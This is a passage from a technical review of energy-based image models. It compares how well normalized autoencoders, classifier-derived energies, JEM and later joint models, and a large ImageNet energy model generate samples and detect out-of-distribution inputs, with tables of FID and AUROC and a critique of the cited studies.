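An early energy-based model that started its chains from a buffer of past samples scored between 0.079 and 0.205 on the same task. The differences among the last three columns are less certain than their differences from the plain autoencoder, because some scores fluctuated by 0.04 to 0.08 over the final ten epochs.

The normalized autoencoder, which Yoon, Noh and Park introduced in 2021, was the first to use reconstruction error as a trained energy. A plain autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its training images, so it can reconstruct outliers equally well. For instance, a network trained on the other nine digits can easily reconstruct a 1 because it is a single stroke. The normalized autoencoder also learns to raise the error on negative samples, so a low error suggests that an image resembles the training data. Its sampling chains also start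 in the latent space, but they need a buffer of earlier samples.

On CIFAR-10, the new method used three autoencoders with codes of 32, 64 and 128 numbers, because longer codes produce finer variations. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | SVHN | Textures | Constant images | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery likelihood with Gaussian noise | 0.882 | 0.447 | 0.988 | 0.438 | 0.640 |
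| Normalized autoencoder | 0.935 | 0.747 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 0.874 |
| New method, single output | 0.986 | 0.658 | 1.000 | 0.558 | 0.731 |
| New method, reconstruction error | 0.981 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.635 | 0.828 |

Replacing Gaussian noise with a different perturbation improved detection on every dataset. Using reconstruction error improved it further on textures, CIFAR-100 and faces. The normalized autoencoder and the model in the last row use the same architecture for the energy, so the differences between their results come from training.

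CIFAR-100 remains difficult for all of them. In the same comparison, an energy-based model that also learns semantic features by contrastive training reached 0.716 on CIFAR-100 and 0.944 on textures, though contrastive training relies on alterations designed for images. The choice of autoencoder also matters. With a single autoencoder, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.827 for 32-number codes and 0.989 for 128-number codes. Using three autoencoders protects against a bad choice, which an engineer could otherwise recognise only by testing on outliers.

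One small experiment compared two energy functions with a known density, a ring of eight Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. Both captured the overall shape, but the one based on reconstruction error came closer to the true density because it assigned lower density away from the ring. In this case, a design meant for detection also improved generative fit.

Yoon and colleagues say they did not optimise their method for generating images from simple noise, which may need longer chains. During training, the chains always start from the code of a real image, so the energy function is not trained to guide pure noise towards an image. Recovery likelihood does train for this, using a sequence of noise levels, but it detects most outliers less well than their method does. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so this trade-off comes from where the chains run.

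### Energies that learn only the support

Xuwang Yin, Shiying Li and Gustavo Rohde train a discriminator using outliers from another data set. Before each update, they change every outlier step by step to raise D, the discriminator's estimate of how likely the outlier is to be in-distribution. Raising D lowers the energy, so the procedure resembles Langevin sampling without the noise.

This changes the optimum again. Suppose the outliers can move anywhere, so that they all end up where D is highest, with value m. The discriminator then maximises the average of log D over the data plus log(1 − m). D is at most m at every data point, so the total is at most log m + log(1 − m), which is largest at m = ½. The best discriminator therefore outputs ½ on every input in the support of the data, common or rare. Its energy is constant there and no lower anywhere else.

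Such a function indicates where data can occur but not how often. In the garden example, it would give the lawn, the cat, the hedgehog and the parked car the same energy, so each would appear in a quarter of the samples from exp(−E). It would also avoid likelihood reversal in the usual sense, because no outlier could have lower energy than a familiar input.

An outlier could still receive the same score as the data. A discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere satisfies the same conditions and detects nothing. In practice, the method avoids this because the outliers can take only a limited number of steps. Some cannot reach the data within that limit, so rejecting them improves the discriminator's objective, and the energy acquires a slope that leads from the outliers towards the data. Yin, Li and Rohde use that slope to generate realistic images, so their network can both generate images and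 reject outliers without representing the density.

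## Energy functions built from classifiers

Liu and colleagues could fine-tune an energy function with outliers because every classifier already defines one. Even without outliers or generative training, this energy often detects out-of-distribution inputs well. But it is not a learned density, because classification training does not determine its values.

### The energy in the logits

A classifier with K classes outputs K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

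p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

The energy is minus the log of the denominator:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

When one logit is much larger than the rest, E(x) is close to minus that logit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.00 and a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are easier to tell apart. Averaged over six OOD sets, using energy instead of confidence cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919.

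Adding any function c(x) to all K logits multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The class probabilities and classification loss stay the same for every input, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x). Setting c(x) = E(x) − G(x) makes the energy equal to any chosen function G(x). Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have energies that rank all inputs in opposite orders.

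Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the energy "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum, and so lowers E(x) for familiar images. But the loss depends only on differences between logits. Suppose all ten logits for an image start at 0, so its energy is −log 10 ≈ −2.3. If training raises the correct logit to 9 and lowers the others to −1, the energy falls to −9.0. If training instead keeps the correct logit at 0 and lowers the others to −10, the energy rises to almost 0. Both outcomes give the same class probabilities. The loss also has no term for inputs outside the training set, so it does not keep their energies high.

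*ETran* (2023) states the claim as a formula by replacing E(x) with −log p(x) − log Z. The two are equal for any energy function if p is the density that the energy defines, but this does not imply that p resembles the density of the data.

In practice, training does not pick c(x) arbitrarily. A typical last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of the same features. The gradient of the classification loss never changes the average of the K weight vectors, while weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this average towards zero. The logits then average zero for every input. Since log p(k|x) = f_k(x) + E(x), averaging over the classes gives

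E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x).

Such an energy depends only on the class probabilities. It is low when the network gives the wrong classes very low probabilities, which helps explain why it can separate two images that the network classifies with nearly equal confidence. It also explains why the energy can detect unfamiliar images, which often lead to less decisive predictions. But the energy need not reflect how common an image is. In the garden-camera example, a hedgehog and an empty lawn would have the same energy if they were equally easy to classify, although the lawn is twelve times as common.

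Sampling is a harder test of whether an energy describes the data. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) tried Langevin sampling on the logits of two pretrained tabular classifiers, without training them to model the density of the inputs. Chains that started from noise did not reach realistic records.

### Training the classifier as a density

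Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the freedom in the logits to store a density. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, defines

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Summing over the classes gives p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, with the same E as before. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the ordinary class probabilities. The log-likelihood of a labelled image is therefore a sum of two terms:

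log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

Grathwohl and colleagues train log p(y|x) with the standard classification loss, which they can compute exactly. They train log p(x) using negative samples from 20-step Langevin chains. 5% of the chains restart from noise, and the rest continue from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples. The two terms have equal weight.

"Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like ..." splits the training objective into log p(x) + log p(y|x) to keep the biased gradient that short MCMC chains give for p(x) out of the classification term. Training on log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.9% to 30.1%. A comparable ordinary classifier reached 95.8%.

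In theory, the weights should not matter. Write p₀(y|x) for the true class probabilities. The logits

f_y(x) = log p₀(x) + log p₀(y|x)

maximise both terms at once, whatever their weights, as long as both weights are positive. The part that classification leaves free is exactly the part that the density needs. Any trade-off between the two terms must therefore come from a limited network, limited data or imperfect training.

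Training with labels does not correct the misalignment that Langevin training can leave between clusters. If every logit in one cluster is 100 too high, the class probabilities there are still correct, so the classification loss does not penalize the error. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the values of log p(x) clustered around a different average for each class, and that the 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. These findings fit such misalignment, but they could also mean that pictures of cars are less varied than the others, since an exact density gives higher values to less varied classes of equal size. Within each class, the images with the highest density had white backgrounds and centred objects, so the tendency to assign higher density to simple images seems to persist when labels are used.

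Young chains in Grathwohl and colleagues' buffer almost always showed frogs and old ones almost always showed cars, which a correct sampler would not produce. The sampler used a step size of 2 with a noise variance of only 0.0001. By Kim and Ye's argument, this ratio of 20,000 would make the model's own density far too flat if the chains ran long enough to converge. Training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation.

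### Do energy-based models detect better than flows?

A JEM differs from a flow in its architecture, its training method and its use of labels. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tried to separate these influences. They began without labels and trained energy functions in three ways:

- Contrastive divergence, here with persistent chains, used Langevin samples as in JEM. Runs with 20 steps per update always diverged, so they used 100.
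- VERA trains a second network to generate the negative samples and keeps them varied with an entropy term.
- Sliced score matching fits the gradient of the log density along random directions and needs no negative samples.

They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. The OOD inputs they call natural outliers were images from other datasets and, for the tabular data, classes they had removed from the training data. Their non-natural outliers were noise, constant inputs and, for the image models, images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

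The table gives the AUPR in per cent for some of the natural outliers, with familiar inputs as positives. When both groups are equally large, random guessing gives about 50%, and ranking every outlier above every familiar input gives 31%. The ± values show the spread between training runs. The classifier column uses the energy of an ordinary classifier.

| Training set | OOD set | Flow | Classifier | Contrastive divergence | VERA | Sliced score matching |
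|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 31.6 | 47.5 ± 4.6 | 60.7 ± 24.6 | 37.3 ± 4.7 | 45.8 ± 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.7 | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 43.9 ± 5.9 | 74.0 ± 2.6 | 57.7 ± 7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 49.0 | 82.5 ± 12.3 | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 67.5 ± 21.6 | 67.9 ± 11.4 |
| Segment | Removed class | 99.1 | 33.4 ± 1.8 | 98.2 ± 2.2 | 94.6 ± 7.2 | 79.4 ± 24.3 |
| Sensorless Drive | Removed classes | 94.4 | 33.0 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 16.2 | 45.7 ± 10.6 | 67.1 ± 20.3 |

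Elflein and colleagues report that, averaged over the data sets, contrastive divergence had a relative gain of 11.9% over the flows and VERA had a gain of 4.3%, while sliced score matching had a loss of 4.3%. They conclude that energy-based models have no consistent advantage.

The averages somewhat favor the energy-based models, because a relative gain is largest where the flow did worst. Contrastive divergence gained 92% on SVHN, where the flow's ranking was almost completely reversed, and lost 41% on CelebA. Contrastive divergence and sliced score matching each beat the flow on only two of the ten natural outlier sets, and VERA beat it on four. Elflein and colleagues also selected the energy-based models by their AUPR on validation outliers, some from the same sets as the test outliers, but used likelihood to decide when to stop training the flows.

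The spread between runs is often larger than the differences between methods. Contrastive divergence had a spread of 24.6 points on SVHN, so one run could look like a good detector and the next like a reversed one, but on MNIST it failed in the same way every time. The classifier's energy did better than the flow on MNIST but was the worst method on both tables, which might be expected since training never fitted it to the density.

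### Labels help with some outliers and harm with others

Elflein and colleagues then added the classification loss to each method, weighted by γ. They report that, at γ = 1, using labels improved detection of natural outliers by 29.61% and worsened detection of non-natural ones by 11.74%. The plain averages over the twelve combinations of method and data set they list are slightly smaller, 25.8% and 11.2%.

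The next table shows both effects for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, again as AUPR in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, no labels | MNIST, labels | Noise, no labels | Noise, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 2.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.8 ± 1.0 |
| VERA | 67.5 ± 21.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 79.3 ± 27.3 | 33.7 ± 3.2 |
| Sliced score matching | 67.9 ± 11.4 | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 49.5 ± 21.2 | 33.7 ± 1.1 |

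With labels, VERA detects handwritten digits almost perfectly but scores random noise as more normal than clothes. A change that improves detection of one kind of outlier can therefore ruin detection of another, whatever its effect on generation. An average over outlier sets depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. Contrastive divergence became only slightly worse at detecting noise, probably because some of its sampling chains start from noise, so training keeps raising the energy of noisy images.

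Labels helped much less on CIFAR-10. The average change on its natural outliers was −10.8% for contrastive divergence, −1.2% for VERA and +7.3% for sliced score matching. For contrastive divergence, AUPR on SVHN fell from 60.7% to 45.1%.

Elflein and colleagues believe labels help by making the network learn content instead of texture. To test this on Fashion-MNIST, they made noise images of varying smoothness. Models trained without labels gave higher density to smoother images, but smoothness did not affect the density under a model trained with labels.

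### Why the density can grow far from the data

They attribute the poor results on noise to a large γ, which makes the density rise with distance from the data. This happens because ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, make each logit a piecewise linear function of the input. Far enough along any straight line, no unit switches between zero and its input any more, and logit k changes at a constant rate b_k. After a long distance t, the energy is therefore close to −b·t plus a constant, where b is the largest of these rates. If b is positive, the density grows exponentially with t.

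The classification loss encourages large differences between logits, which tends to make these rates differ. If two classes have logits 0.5t and −0.5t, the energy is about −5 at t = 10 and −50 at t = 100, so the density is e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times higher at the farther point. Doubling the logits squares this ratio without changing the predicted class. If the logits average zero, as weight decay encourages, the largest rate cannot be negative, so the density cannot keep falling in any direction.

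The log p(x) term should prevent this, because a high density far from the data takes probability away from the training images. But when training uses negative samples, the term raises the energy only where those samples land, and a larger γ weakens it relative to the classification term. Elflein and colleagues evaluated the density at inputs of increasing size and found that it grew exponentially at higher values of γ. They conclude that detecting both natural and non-natural outliers well requires tuning γ. That tuning would require examples of both kinds.

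Distance from the data cannot fully explain these results. Images with pixel values up to 255 lie much farther from the data than noise does, yet labels raised VERA's AUPR on them from 72.4% to 100% for Fashion-MNIST and from 63.5% to 92.1% for CIFAR-10. The rates b_k depend on direction, so the density may rise towards some distant inputs and fall towards others.

### Classifier features and bottlenecks

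To avoid tuning γ, Elflein and colleagues first trained a classifier, then fitted an energy function to its features without using labels. Detection improved by an average of 53.65% on natural outliers and 10.98% on non-natural ones, compared with energy functions trained on pixels. With contrastive divergence, the AUPR for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 60.7% to 97.4%, and the spread between runs fell from 24.6 points to 1.2. Flows also improved when trained on classifier features, so the features seem to matter more than the type of density model.

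The average for non-natural outliers again hides some failures. For Fashion-MNIST and contrastive divergence, the AUPR on images with pixel values up to 255 fell from 100% to 35.8%. The energy function receives only the classifier's features, so a strange image that produces ordinary features gets an energy similar to that of familiar images.

Bottlenecks, which had improved detection in flows, also helped here. Elflein and colleagues compressed the features to a fifth of their original size after each block of the network. They report better average detection of natural outliers for every method, with gains of 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 68% on Fashion-MNIST. Unlike labels, bottlenecks usually improved detection of non-natural outliers as well. Results varied between individual outlier sets. With contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, the AUPR rose from 60.7% to 78.0% on SVHN but fell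 from 76.2% to 63.5% on textures. None of these experiments measured sample quality or held-out likelihood, so they do not show whether better detection came with worse generative fit.

### Later joint models

Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, trained JEM with an optimiser that favours smoother energy functions. They also stopped using augmented training images in the term for log p(x), because these harmed sample quality. They report a single model that improves on JEM in classification, generation and OOD detection. JEM's weaknesses therefore came at least partly from its training and not from a necessary trade-off.

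More recent work has often balanced other abilities. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, aim for accuracy, realistic samples and resistance to adversarial attacks. They add a third term to the objective, which trains the network to lower the energy of images that have been slightly changed to raise it. On CIFAR-10, their best model classified 90.4% of clean images correctly and 66.1% under a standard set of attacks. They did not measure OOD detection, and their method could make one form of it, detecting attacked images, harder. The method helps the classifier resist attacks by shrinking the energy difference between an image and its attacked version, but a detector needs that difference to be large. It averaged 10.18 in an ordinary classifier, 5.93 in JEM and 0.89 in their model.

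d'Hondt and colleagues compared joint models on 29 tabular data sets. Their energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than the best alternatives. Two of the three avoided Langevin chains during training by comparing each record with noisy copies of it. The study mentions OOD detection as a use for joint models but evaluates only prediction and generation.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic study of the relative weight of the two terms, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 JEMs with weights ranging from pure classification to pure density modelling, and rescaled the gradients of the two terms, which can otherwise differ by orders of magnitude. In all six comparisons with human vision, the best match was an intermediate model, with 30% to 80% of the weight on the density term. These comparisons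 do not measure detection either, because the study uses "out-of-distribution" to refer to recognising objects in altered images.

Chang Ortega and colleagues found that their models relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture as the weight on the density term grew. This seems to contradict Elflein and colleagues, who found that models trained without labels responded mainly to smoothness and texture. The difference is likely because Chang Ortega and colleagues trained their ImageNet models on the codes of a pretrained autoencoder, which had already removed much of the fine detail that dominates a density over pixels.

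## What measurements of both abilities show

If generation and detection conflict in practice, models that generate better should be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Most of the studies so far measured only one ability, but a few measured both.

### Energy-based models of CIFAR-10

In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained a model on CIFAR-10 that later papers call IGEBM, and reported its FID and AUROC. In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) corrected a shortcut in this kind of training. In *Learning Probabilistic Models from Generator Latent Spaces with Hat EBM*, Hill, Nijkamp and colleagues (2022) combined an energy function with a generator network. The table lists these models with JEM and VERA, whose figures come from comparisons in the later papers. The last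 four columns give the AUROC with energy as the detection score. Interpolations are blends of two CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | FID | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Textures | Interpolations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 40.6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| JEM | 38.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| VERA | 27.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | not given | 0.86 |
| Improved contrastive divergence | 25.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
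| Hat EBM | 19.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | not given | not given |

On SVHN and CIFAR-100, the five models ranked in the same order as generators and as detectors. If the two abilities were unrelated, five models would fall into the same order by chance once in 120 times. The pattern didn't hold for interpolations, because IGEBM, the worst generator, detected them better than the model with improved contrastive divergence did.

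The pattern also depends on which published figures one uses. IGEBM's FID is 40.6 for a single model, 38.2 for an ensemble of its last ten snapshots, and 37.9 with class labels, and later papers quote all three. Yang, Su and Ji list VERA's CIFAR-10 FID as 30.5 instead of 27.5. They also ran VERA on CIFAR-100 with two settings of a weight, which gave an FID of 29.5 with 72.2% accuracy and an FID of 25.1 with 48.7% accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 FIDs may also come from different settings, in which case VERA's AUROC belongs to only one of them.

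Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.67 for JEM on CIFAR-100, but the comparison by Hill, Nijkamp and colleagues appears to give 0.87. If the higher figure is correct, JEM matches Hat EBM's AUROC despite having twice the FID.

A model that generates better images is not always better at detecting out-of-distribution data. Recovery likelihood, which trains an energy function to undo small steps of noise, has an FID of 9.6 on CIFAR-10, half that of Hat EBM. Yet in Yoon and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.640 on CelebA and 0.438 on CIFAR-100, while Hat EBM reached 0.94 and 0.87 on the same datasets. Recovery likelihood's FID and AUROCs come from different papers, so they may not describe the same trained network.

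Other kinds of model fit the pattern even less well. Diffusion models reach an FID of about 3 on CIFAR-10, but when Kamkari and colleagues tested one's likelihoods on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.064. Classifiers fine-tuned on outliers reach an AUROC of 0.99 on SVHN, although they were not trained to generate images.

The agreement among the five models may reflect general progress in training energy-based models. The later models had better architectures and more stable training, which could improve both abilities without either causing the other. Selective reporting probably strengthens the pattern too, since researchers have more reason to include a detection test in a paper about generation when the result is good.

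### How better sampling could help both

The work by Du and colleagues suggests one way in which the two abilities could improve together. Contrastive divergence minimises

KL(p₀‖p) − KL(q‖p),

where q is the distribution of the negative samples after a few sampling steps. Changing the network's parameters changes q as well as p, but researchers usually ignore the effect on q because it is hard to compute. Du and colleagues found that it is not negligible, and they account for it with an additional loss:

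(the average of E over the negative samples) − (the entropy of the negative samples).

This loss adjusts the parameters only through their effect on the last sampling step. It is lower when the energy function's own sampler produces varied images with low energy. The entropy estimate uses the distance from each negative sample to the nearest of 100 earlier ones. This estimate is crude in high dimensions, but it is needed only to keep the samples from all becoming alike.

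They also alter images between sampling runs, for instance by flipping or blurring them, so that chains can move between distant parts of the distribution, and they sum energies computed at three image resolutions. FID was 169.7 with none of these changes, 53.8 with the alterations and the three resolutions, and 25.1 once they added the loss.

Du and colleagues suggest that chains that explore more widely remove spurious regions of low energy, and that this improves detection. This is plausible because energies can stay wrong wherever training chains never go. It also fits their finding that after 1,000 steps down the energy gradient, IGEBM's images took on strange hues, while the new model's still looked natural. However, when they compared the separate changes, they measured sample quality and stability rather than detection, so we don't know which changes improved detection.

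### FID depends on more than the energy function

A detector uses only the energy function, whereas FID depends on every component that helps produce the samples. In Hat EBM, an image is the sum G(z) + y, where G is the generator, z is its random input and y is a correction found by Langevin sampling. The energy function takes this sum as its input, so Hill, Nijkamp and colleagues test a new image by computing its energy without the generator.

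The choice of generator strongly affects the FID, which was 19.3 with a generator trained together with the energy function, 14.0 with one from a pretrained adversarial network, and 26.0 with the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder. The AUROCs in the table are for the model with the jointly trained generator.

*Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (Cui and Han, 2023) reports an FID of 9.26 on CIFAR-10. Its method also uses a generator to start the Langevin chains, and trains it on real images as well as on samples the chains have improved. An earlier method whose generator learned only from improved samples had an FID of 33.6. On CelebA, the generator's own images had an FID of 5.94, and 30 Langevin steps lowered it only to 5.15. Most of the quality therefore comes from the generator, so the low FID is weak evidence about the energies a detector would use.

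SADA-JEM, the joint model of Yang, Su and Ji, has no separate generator. Its FID is 9.41, compared with 38.4 for JEM, and it also detects out-of-distribution inputs better. Both models learn from labels and use the same kind of energy, so the comparison is fairer than most.

Training SADA-JEM with more sampling steps worsened its FID, from 9.41 with five steps to 11.4 with ten and 13.1 with twenty, but slightly raised its classification accuracy, from 95.5% to 96.1%. Yang, Su and Ji see a possible trade-off between image quality and accuracy. Measuring out-of-distribution detection at each number of steps would show whether it follows image quality or accuracy.

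FID can change even when the network stays the same. Lee and colleagues sampled from their energy-based model of ImageNet with 40, 60 and 80 Langevin steps and got FIDs of 7.63, 3.82 and 4.72. The energy function was the same each time, so its AUROC was too. Longer chains gave sharper, more typical images but less variety.

### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids many of these problems, because the architecture and the data stay the same. Du and Mordatch write that their measure of detection correlated well with training progress, but they give no figures. Since FID usually improves during training, this is mild evidence that the two abilities develop together.

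Zemouri reached a less favourable conclusion. In each of thirteen runs on MNIST, he trained an energy function together with an autoencoder and chose checkpoints by four rules. The table shows the range of FID under each rule and the share of generated digits that a classifier could not recognise with confidence. The buffer holds samples saved during training.

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | FID | Unrecognised digits |
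|---|---|---|
| Lowest FID of the buffer | 7,743–10,386 | 2.3–4.7% |
| Lowest FID of newly generated images | 2,834–4,589 | 2.1–4.8% |
| Largest energy gap between training images and the buffer | 8,790–20,593 | 2.2–11.2% |
| Last checkpoint | 5,068–16,161 | 1.9–19.0% |

Zemouri considers the energy gap the selection rule most closely related to detection. The gap is the difference in energy between training images and the model's own samples, not between training images and outliers. A model whose samples matched the data perfectly would have no gap, so choosing the largest gap favours checkpoints with poor samples almost by definition, whether or not they detect outliers well. The rule's poor FIDs therefore don't by themselves show that detection and generative fit conflict.

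For detection, he reports the best AUROC that each run reached at any point in training, not the AUROC under each rule. It lies between 0.965 and 0.984 in the nine runs he lists, for an outlier set he does not name. He reports that the best checkpoints for detection and for generation differ, but without the AUROC of the checkpoints with the best FID, we can't tell whether choosing those checkpoints lowers AUROC by 0.001 or by much more.

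He also sees a clear connection between very low buffer energies and good detection, but his results hardly support it. The run with the lowest buffer energy, −5.02, had the second-lowest AUROC of the nine runs.

### Partly trained flows

Montazeran and Köthe (2025) argue in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* that full training is often unnecessary for detection and sometimes harmful. They trained Glow for 250 epochs on each of nine image sets, five in colour and four in greyscale, and compared the final models with earlier checkpoints.

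Their detection score is based on how strongly an image would change the network if training continued on it. For each layer, they compute

log ‖∇ log p(x)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to that layer's parameters. They fit a Gaussian to the values that familiar images produce in each layer, and add up how unusual a new image's values are under these Gaussians. An image can thus be suspicious because its gradients are unusually large or unusually small.

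The table gives the AUROC for single images in some of their tests. ImageNet images here have 32×32 pixels.

| Training set | Early checkpoint | OOD set | Early AUROC | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Epoch 10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN | Epoch 10 | ImageNet | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CelebA | Epoch 50 | SVHN | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | SVHN | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | CelebA | 0.541 | 0.414 |
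| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | ImageNet | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet | Epoch 40 | SVHN | 0.895 | 0.999 |

The early checkpoint did better on 16 of the 20 pairs of colour data sets and worse on three. However, only seven of the 16 improvements were larger than 0.01, while all three declines were. Each test used 1,000 images from each data set, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be chance.

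The choice of checkpoint may also make partial training look better than it is. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten early epochs, and the one they report varies between data sets from the first to the 150th. If they chose it by its AUROC, they compared the best of ten early models with a single final model. An engineer could not choose a checkpoint this way without examples of the outliers.

The decline on SVHN looks more convincing because it occurs for all four outlier sets and reaches 0.074. Montazeran and Köthe explain that house numbers are simpler than the other images, and that detection relies mainly on textures and other low-level features, which the network learns early. On ImageNet, further training instead widened the gap between familiar images and outliers.

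They report one comparison for plain likelihood, in which detection got worse as fit improved: the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against traffic signs fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 at the end of training. They attribute this to a growing overlap between the two data sets' likelihoods, and cite the argument by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the true density. That argument proves that such a model exists, but gives no reason to expect that stopping training early would produce one.

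### A large model on ImageNet

The comparisons so far use small images and mostly old models. Lee and colleagues' 2026 transformer energy-based model has 609 million parameters. Like the diffusion transformers in their comparison, it works on compressed codes from a pretrained autoencoder, which reduces a 256×256 colour image to a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position.

DiT and SiT are diffusion-type transformers. SiT with REPA is SiT trained to match its internal features to those of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. All FIDs were computed without guidance, and the other columns give AUROC.

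| Model | FID | iNaturalist | Textures | Places365 | SUN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 9.62 | 0.777 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 8.30 | 0.733 | 0.426 | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| SiT with REPA | 5.90 | 0.780 | 0.438 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| Energy-based model | 3.82 | 0.904 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.717 |

The energy-based model has both the best FID and the best mean AUROC, although DiT is better at detecting Places365 scenes. Among the three diffusion models, mean AUROC falls as FID improves, but this apparent trade-off depends on Places365. Without that outlier set, their means are 0.574, 0.557 and 0.573, and the trade-off disappears.

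The comparison also uses different detection scores. The energy-based model's detection score is its energy. For DiT, Lee and colleagues add noise ε to the code of an image and measure how badly the network predicts that noise:

‖ε − ε̂‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. For the SiT models, they use the corresponding error in the predicted velocity. Each score requires one pass through the network, so the costs are comparable. But a diffusion model's likelihood involves many noise levels, and an error measured at one of them is only a rough substitute. The result therefore shows that the energy makes a better cheap detection score than this error does. It does not show that the energy-based model represents the density of photographs better.

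The energy-based model's advantage might also come from learning to match DINOv2's features. To test this, Lee and colleagues included SiT with REPA, which matches the same features. Its AUROCs are close to those of ordinary SiT on every dataset except Places365, where it scores lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that matching DINOv2's features does not explain the advantage on its own.

This control is useful but incomplete, because matching features might help an energy function recognise unfamiliar content without changing how well a diffusion model predicts noise. Ding and colleagues showed that DINOv2 features are good for detection.

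A more direct control would be the same energy-based model trained without DINOv2 features. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model that had an FID of 19.9 with these features and 42.8 without them. They tested detection only on the large model with the features, so we don't know whether the features also improve detection.

Lee and colleagues also use the network slightly differently to measure the two abilities. They compute the FID from images generated for a given class. For detection, the class of a new image is unknown, so they use an energy that doesn't depend on class. The network learned this energy because they hid the class label 15% of the time during training.

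Finally, this model may be a poor density estimate despite its good FID. The sampler multiplies the energy gradient by 500 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A correct Langevin step with that much noise would multiply the gradient by 0.00125, 400,000 times less. By Kim and Ye's argument, the samples come from a distribution much closer to exp(−400,000E) than to exp(−E). This rescaling does not harm detection, but the model's held-out likelihood could be very poor.

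### What else differs between the models

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. IGEBM limits how sharply its energy can change, while the model with improved contrastive divergence drops this limit and adds attention layers. Hat EBM uses another architecture. JEM learns from labels, and Elflein and colleagues found that labels can improve detection of some outliers and worsen detection of others.

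The choice of outlier sets can also decide the result. IGEBM has an AUROC of 1.00 on random noise but only 0.30 on images of a single colour, so adding or removing either set changes its average considerably. Du and Mordatch report an average of 0.62 over five sets. The later paper by Du and colleagues drops the noise and single-colour sets, adds CIFAR-100, and reports an average of 0.57 over four sets.

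Papers can report very different figures for the same model on the same pair of data sets. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC is 0.32 in Du and Mordatch, 0.158 in Hendrycks and colleagues, and 0.071 in Bitterwolf and colleagues. For Glow, it is 0.24 in Du and Mordatch and 0.072 in Kim and colleagues. These differences are about as large as many of those between energy-based models in the first table, and they come from details that most comparisons ignore.

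Most of the papers report a single AUROC for each model and outlier set, although Elflein and colleagues' results varied widely between runs. Small changes in training can affect results as much as the seed does. On Fashion-MNIST, changing how 5% of the sampling chains were started was enough to make one model a good detector and another with the same architecture a good generator.

### An experiment that could isolate a trade-off

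To show a trade-off, an experiment should vary only the balance between the two objectives. Researchers would train one architecture on one data set with the loss

(1 − w) · (density loss) + w · (detection loss),

and increase w from 0 to 1 in steps. Both losses would act on the same energy function. Chang Ortega and colleagues varied a weight in this way, but between density and classification.

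The detection loss would compare training images with outliers from one source, and the test outliers would come from others. A badly chosen loss could itself create a conflict. For example, the two hinges in Liu and colleagues' loss fix the absolute level of the energy, although adding a constant to every energy leaves the density unchanged. A loss on the difference between two energies, like that of Wu and colleagues, avoids this restriction.

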